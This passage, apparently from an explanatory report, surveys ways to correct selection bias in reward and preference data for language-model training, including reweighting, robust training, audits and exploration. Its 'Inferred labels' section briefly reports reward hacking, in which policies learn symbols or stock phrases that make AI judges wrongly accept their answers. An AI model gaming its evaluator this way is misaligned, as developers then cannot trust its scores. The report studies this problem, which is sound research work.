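Suppose the loan officer who interviewed the 1,000 applicants had recorded a hunch about each one, so that the lender could treat the safer and riskier halves separately. The true overall default rate is 30 percent.

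| Predicted default rate, safer / riskier | Assumed propensity, safer / riskier | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% / 18% (wrong) | 80% / 20% (right) | 18% | +12 points | 30% |
| 10% / 50% (right) | 50% / 50% (wrong) | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| 18% / 18% (wrong) | 50% / 50% (wrong) | 18% | 0 | 18% |

The estimate is right if either component is right. The last row shows what the lender would get without the hunch, because the lender then could not tell the two halves apart in either component.

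*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies doubly robust estimation to preference training. The method estimates how often a new policy's answers would beat the old policy's. It uses a preference model to predict the result of each comparison, then corrects the model's errors using pairs that people have judged, weighted by π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x). The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the preference model and the weights, so it is small when both are roughly right and zero when either is exact.

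They tested the estimator on generated film reviews, where they knew that the true figure was 68.1 percent. They broke the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the propensities by using probabilities from the wrong language model. When at least one component was intact, the error became small with a moderate number of samples. When both were broken, the error was much larger and hardly fell beyond 800 samples.

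The method trains the policy to maximise its estimated win rate minus a KL penalty. GPT-4o judged the results. On summarisation, the method's answers beat those of seven variants of direct preference optimisation between 57.5 and 98.5 percent of the time. The results on general dialogue were less decisive. The version with a Bradley-Terry preference model did about as well as ordinary direct preference optimisation, and on unfamiliar instructions the method only matched the variants designed for noisy labels.

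A developer with logged probabilities already has one component exactly right, so the method is much more promising for answers than it was for the Monedo loans. The method still requires a limit on how much more likely the new policy can make any answer. In practice, Xu and colleagues also cap very large weights, so part of the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of raters. The "true" preference in this method is the preference of whoever judged the pairs, so if the developer hired raters because they agreed with it, the method will accurately estimate those raters' preferences. Both components are guesses when the method is used to estimate users' preferences.

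### Distributionally robust training

Reweighting requires a known target population. Sometimes a developer knows only that future prompts will differ somewhat from those in the training data. Mandal and colleagues set a radius ρ and train the reward model to minimise its loss on the worst mix of data within that distance:

minimise over r: the highest average loss of r on any mix within ρ of the training mix

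With this measure of distance, ρ = 0.2 lets a fifth of the weight move. In a batch of ten comparisons, each starts with 10 percent of the weight. The method moves all the weight from the two comparisons that the reward model predicts best to the one it predicts worst, which then has 30 percent. At ρ = 1, the worst-predicted comparison gets all the weight.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model this way and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark with a different mix of tasks from the training data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the model got right.

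| Radius ρ | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The best average is only 0.6 points above standard training, which could be noise, since the standard errors are about half a point. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, but hard chat got worse. A radius of 0.4 lowered scores by 11 points on average.

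With the robust version of direct preference optimisation, accuracy on one unfamiliar test set rose from 61.1 to 64.4 percent at ρ = 0.4. Accuracy on data like the training set also rose, so protection against distribution shift can't fully explain the improvement.

The developer has to guess the radius. In the hiring example, the dissenting group falls from 30 to 7 percent, a distance of 0.23, which is slightly outside ρ = 0.2. When only 1 percent of users react, the distance between them and all users could be as large as 0.99. The worst-predicted comparisons may also include many labelling mistakes, which the method would emphasise. Because the algorithm only reweights the comparisons it has, it offers no protection when a kind of answer or rater is missing altogether.

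### Randomising how strict the filter is

To use contraction as researchers did with bail judges, a developer would have to assign pairs at random to raters who differ in how often they skip unclear comparisons.

Unlike a bail judge, who only determines whether the outcome becomes known, a rater also supplies the outcome. Two raters may prefer different answers in the same pair, so a difference between lenient and strict raters could reflect their tastes rather than which pairs they kept. To avoid this, the developer could have one group decide which pairs to keep and draw the raters for all the kept pairs from a single separate pool.

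Old datasets are unlikely to be suitable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that detailed logs of which tasks went to which raters are often missing, and without them nobody can check whether tasks were assigned randomly.

Filter thresholds fit the design better, because the threshold affects whether a run stays in the data but not whether it was correct. Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *SAYER*, studied a close parallel in cloud computing, where a Microsoft Azure system decides how many minutes to wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. Waiting ten minutes also shows what would have happened with any shorter wait, but rebooting after three doesn't show what would have happened after four. When the researchers used these one-sided records from production to estimate how a proposed rule would perform, the estimates were off by 9 percent, and adding more of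 the same data didn't reduce the error. To correct it, they randomised some of the waiting times, logged the probability of each, and used those probabilities to reweight the data.

A developer could do the same with a pass mark. Suppose it normally keeps runs that score at least 0.8, but lowers the mark to 0.5 for a random tenth of all runs. Runs scoring from 0.5 up to 0.8 then have a 10 percent chance of being kept, so each kept one counts ten times in the estimate, while runs scoring 0.8 or more are always kept and count once. If people check the kept runs, the developer can estimate how many of the runs passing any mark from 0.5 upwards would be correct, but it learns nothing about runs below 0.5. Lécuyer and colleagues also assume that one decision doesn't affect later cases, but training on the kept runs changes what the model does next, so the developer would need a new estimate for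 each round.

If the developer still has the discarded runs, checking a random sample of them is simpler. Random pass marks are more useful when storage limits or privacy rules require the developer to delete runs immediately.

### Inferred labels

Using an AI judge to fill in missing labels is a form of reject inference, and the judge's errors enter the training data in the same way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checks used in training, cites a language-model judge with 33.6 percent false positives and 16.2 percent false negatives on a set of mathematics problems.

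Suppose that 200 of 1,000 discarded answers are correct, and a judge accepts 33.6 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 16.2 percent of the correct ones. It accepts about 168 correct answers and 269 wrong ones, so 62 percent of the answers it recovers are wrong. Anyone who treated its verdicts as the truth would also put the share of correct answers at about 44 percent instead of 20. If the developer knew the two error rates, it could correct that share:

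(0.436 − 0.336) / (1 − 0.336 − 0.162) = 0.20

That wouldn't show which accepted answers were wrong. A stricter judge would be better for recovering training data. The review mentions one that accepted 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. At those rates, it would recover 122 correct answers and 16 wrong ones.

A judge's error rates measured before training may not hold during training, because the policy can learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The review cites experiments in which single symbols or generic opening phrases raised average false-positive rates to 80.6 percent for one large open model and 14.6 percent for GPT-4o. In another experiment, a policy lost 43 percent of the reward it had gained from a judge of reasoning steps when researchers rephrased its answers.

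Inferred labels are most useful when the judge has information that the original filter didn't use. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a program that marks mathematics answers by comparing them with a known solution. The program had rejected about 226,000 answers. Two AI judges, also given the known solution, agreed that 87,000 of these (38.5 percent) were correct. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. Most of the program's errors came from answers that contained ordinary words, unusual formatting or different notation.

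These errors also made reinforcement learning less efficient. Early in training, the program found no correct answer for 50 percent of prompts, while the AI judges found none for 35 percent. The researchers then trained a small model to re-check rejected answers during training, which improved pass rates by up to 10 percent. The manual check covered only answers that both judges had accepted, so it cannot be used to estimate how many correct answers they missed.

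An AI judge has no such advantage when the missing labels are other people's preferences. If it learned from the hired raters, it can only extend their preferences to the pairs they didn't see, much as fuzzy augmentation reproduced the lender's original model.

### Worst-case bounds

Bounds avoid guessing the missing labels. If a share s of cases have labels and their average outcome is m, the average for all cases lies between

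s · m and s · m + (1 − s)

For the 1,000 loan applicants, the range is 9 to 59 percent. In reward data, the range can be narrow enough to use. Suppose raters skip 8 percent of the comparisons between two styles and prefer the first style in 60 percent of the rest. The first style would then win 55 percent of all comparisons if raters preferred it in none of the skipped pairs, and 63 percent if they preferred it in all of them, so it comes out ahead either way. If they skip 30 percent, the range is 42 to 72 percent and either style could be ahead. Chatbot users react to responses too rarely for the range to be useful.

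Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, use bounds to train a model that makes decisions repeatedly. They first show how badly ordinary retraining can go wrong, using an example in which every applicant would repay. One group makes up 10 percent of applicants and another makes up 90 percent. The model has a single adjustable number θ, which can't be negative, and predicts repayment with probability σ(θ) for the smaller group and σ(−θ) for the larger.

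If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best choice would be θ = 0, which gives both groups a 50 percent chance of repayment. But any positive θ leads the lender to accept only the smaller group. Everyone in that group repays, so retraining pushes θ as high as it can go, and a higher limit makes the model worse. With a limit of 5, the model gives the larger group a 0.7 percent chance of repayment, although every member would have repaid.

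Their alternative applies the ordinary loss to accepted applicants and a pessimistic loss to rejected ones, based on an assumed range for each applicant's chance of repayment. With a standard logistic model, the gap between one round of this training and training on complete data is at most a constant times

share of cases without labels × average width of the assumed range

If half the cases have no label and the range is 0 to 100 percent, multiplying the unlabeled share by the width of the range gives 0.5. If outside knowledge narrows the range to 20 points, the product falls to 0.1. In a lending simulation, the method's results came close to those of training with every outcome known. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that repeated training stays within a limited distance of the right model, but they don't prove that it converges.

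A reward model could use the same kind of loss for skipped or filtered comparisons. The method can't narrow the range for an answer unlike any that raters have seen, and giving such an answer a very pessimistic score would mainly steer the policy away from it.

### Audit samples

If the developer can still label discarded cases, a random sample replaces most of these assumptions. Suppose someone could find out how 200 of the 500 rejected loan applicants would have behaved. About 84 of them, or 42 percent, would have defaulted. Combining this with the 18 percent rate among accepted borrowers gives

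0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 42% = 30%

with a 95 percent margin of roughly 3 points. Even 50 applicants would give a margin of about 6.5 points, much better than the 50-point range without an audit. The result doesn't depend on why the officer rejected anyone, because the audit selects at random. The 200 audited cases can also go into the training data with a weight of 500/200 = 2.5.

A lender could get these labels only by approving the applicants, as Monedo did, and taking the losses from the 84 defaults. Reward data is cheaper to audit. Labelling 200 discarded pairs would cost $400 to $1,000, at $2 to $5 per comparison.

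An audit of a filter should check both what it accepts and what it rejects. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a small model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, and used a separate program for each statement to check the answers. One of the researchers judged 101 answers that the programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected. Two of the accepted answers were wrong and two of the rejected ones were right. This is good evidence that the checks worked, but with only 76 rejections in the sample, the true share of rejections that were wrong could be from under 1 percent to about 9 percent.

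Small error rates matter more when a filter rejects most cases. If such a check accepted 100 answers and rejected 900, those rates would imply about 98 correct answers among the accepted ones and 24 among the rejected. The filter would have discarded about a fifth of all correct answers.

The audit also needs to cover many tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs written by AI models, found that between 88 and 96 percent of wrong rejections came from programs that rejected everything on their task. Suppose a developer has ten rejected runs for each of 100 tasks, and the check is broken in this way on 30 of them. Auditing all ten runs on 20 random tasks takes 200 judgements, but the estimated share of broken checks could easily be off by 10 percentage points. Auditing two runs from every task also takes 200 judgements and would cover all 30 broken checks.

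Targeted audits find faults quickly but can't estimate how common they are. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a review of tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 percent of the reviewed tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. If nobody looked at the other tasks, the share of flawed tasks in the benchmark could be anywhere from 16 to 100 percent. Reviewing a random sample of those other tasks would narrow that range. OpenAI later reviewed SWE-Bench Pro in a similar way, using a pipeline to flag tasks that were likely to be flawed.

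The auditors must be able to supply the missing judgement. If a developer hired raters for agreeing with it, those raters can't show what the rejected applicants would have preferred. The developer would have to pay some of the rejected applicants to judge the same pairs. Even then, the audit would describe only applicants, who may differ from the public.

### Cases that an audit can't reach

Some outcomes can't be audited later because they could only be observed at the time and weren't recorded. A developer can ask former users whether they were satisfied, but many won't reply and others won't remember. If the developer contacts 200 randomly chosen former users and 60 reply, 45 of them satisfied, the satisfaction rate among those who replied is 75 percent. The rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 22.5 to 92.5 percent, depending on whether the other 140 were satisfied. Following a random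 panel of users from the start works better, but some of them may still not answer.

Runs on live systems can also be hard to judge later. A reviewer can read the record of what an agent did, but may be unable to tell whether an email the agent never sent would have solved the customer's problem.

An audit of a filter can't show which tasks are missing from the data. The programs in Zouak and colleagues' experiment were nearly always right, but every statement in the training set was false. Training the model to imitate counterexamples reduced the share of true theorems it recognised as true from 27 percent to zero. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward later raised the share to 65 percent, even though this training also used only false statements. The researchers discovered the problem by testing the model on true theorems, which the filter had never handled.

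### Exploring to obtain new labels

Unlike an audit, which samples existing cases, exploration creates labels for kinds of case that current decisions leave out. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out how much a lender should explore when it faces a stream of similar applicants and doesn't know how many will repay.

Suppose each repaid loan earns 0.2 and each default costs 0.8, so lending is profitable only if more than 80 percent of borrowers repay. After 3 of 4 borrowers have repaid, the estimated rate is 75 percent, and at that rate the next loan loses 0.05 on average. If the lender cares enough about future profits, it should continue anyway, because the true rate might well be above 80 percent, and then later loans would be profitable on average. After 750 of 1,000 have repaid, a true rate above 80 percent is very unlikely, and the lender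 should stop.

Wei proves that if later profits count for less than earlier ones, the best rule starts lenient and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. But a lender that stops lending to a group also stops learning about it, so a run of early defaults can exclude the group permanently, even if most of its members would have repaid. If only the long-run average profit matters, the best rule always leaves some chance of acceptance. According to Wei, Kilbertus and colleagues had earlier shown that a fixed cut-off can prevent later decision rules from ever reaching the best one. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) highlights research in which decisions often need some randomness to explore enough.

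A developer can explore more freely than a lender, because rating a bad answer costs the same as rating a good one. The developer can request comparisons of answers from older models or human writers, add new kinds of prompt, and have agents try unusual approaches in a simulator. Exploring is riskier when real users receive the answers or an agent acts on live systems, because a bad attempt can then do harm, as a bad loan does.

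Exploration also has to be broad enough to find what is missing from the data. If all the models and writers the developer uses have the same habits, sampling randomly among them will repeat those habits.

### Comparing the corrections

The table summarises how well each correction works at the four points where selection enters reward data.

| Correction | What it requires | Answers | Raters | Users | Runs |
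|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Known propensities above zero | Works with logged probabilities, but is noisy for rare answers | Works if a lottery admits some rejected applicants | Unreliable, since propensities are unknown | Works if a lottery keeps some failures |
| Doubly robust estimation | Correct propensities or correct predictions | Promising with logged probabilities | Doesn't correct who was hired | No guarantee, since both parts are guesses | Needs a lottery to keep some failures |
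| Distributionally robust training | A target population close to the training data | Helps with small changes in prompts, at best | Can't restore missing views | Too few users react | Can't restore discarded failures |
| Randomised strictness | Random assignment, and strictness that affects only what stays | Possible when choosing which pairs to keep | Needs a separate pool to judge the pairs | Can randomise requests for feedback, but not willingness to reply | Good fit for pass marks |
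| Inferred labels | A judge that is accurate on unlabelled cases | Useful when a known solution exists | Repeats the views of existing raters | Guesses what silent users thought | Useful when a reliable check exists |
| Worst-case bounds | A possible range for each missing label | No help for unfamiliar answers | Useful when raters skip few pairs | Range usually too wide | Useful when few verdicts are missing |
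| Audit sample | Stored cases and a trustworthy judge | Best choice for answers already sampled | Must include rejected applicants | Limited by non-response and memory | Best choice for stored runs |
| Exploration | A way to produce or reach missing cases | Best choice for answers never sampled | Recruit outside the usual pool | Follow a random panel from the start | Try new approaches in a simulator |
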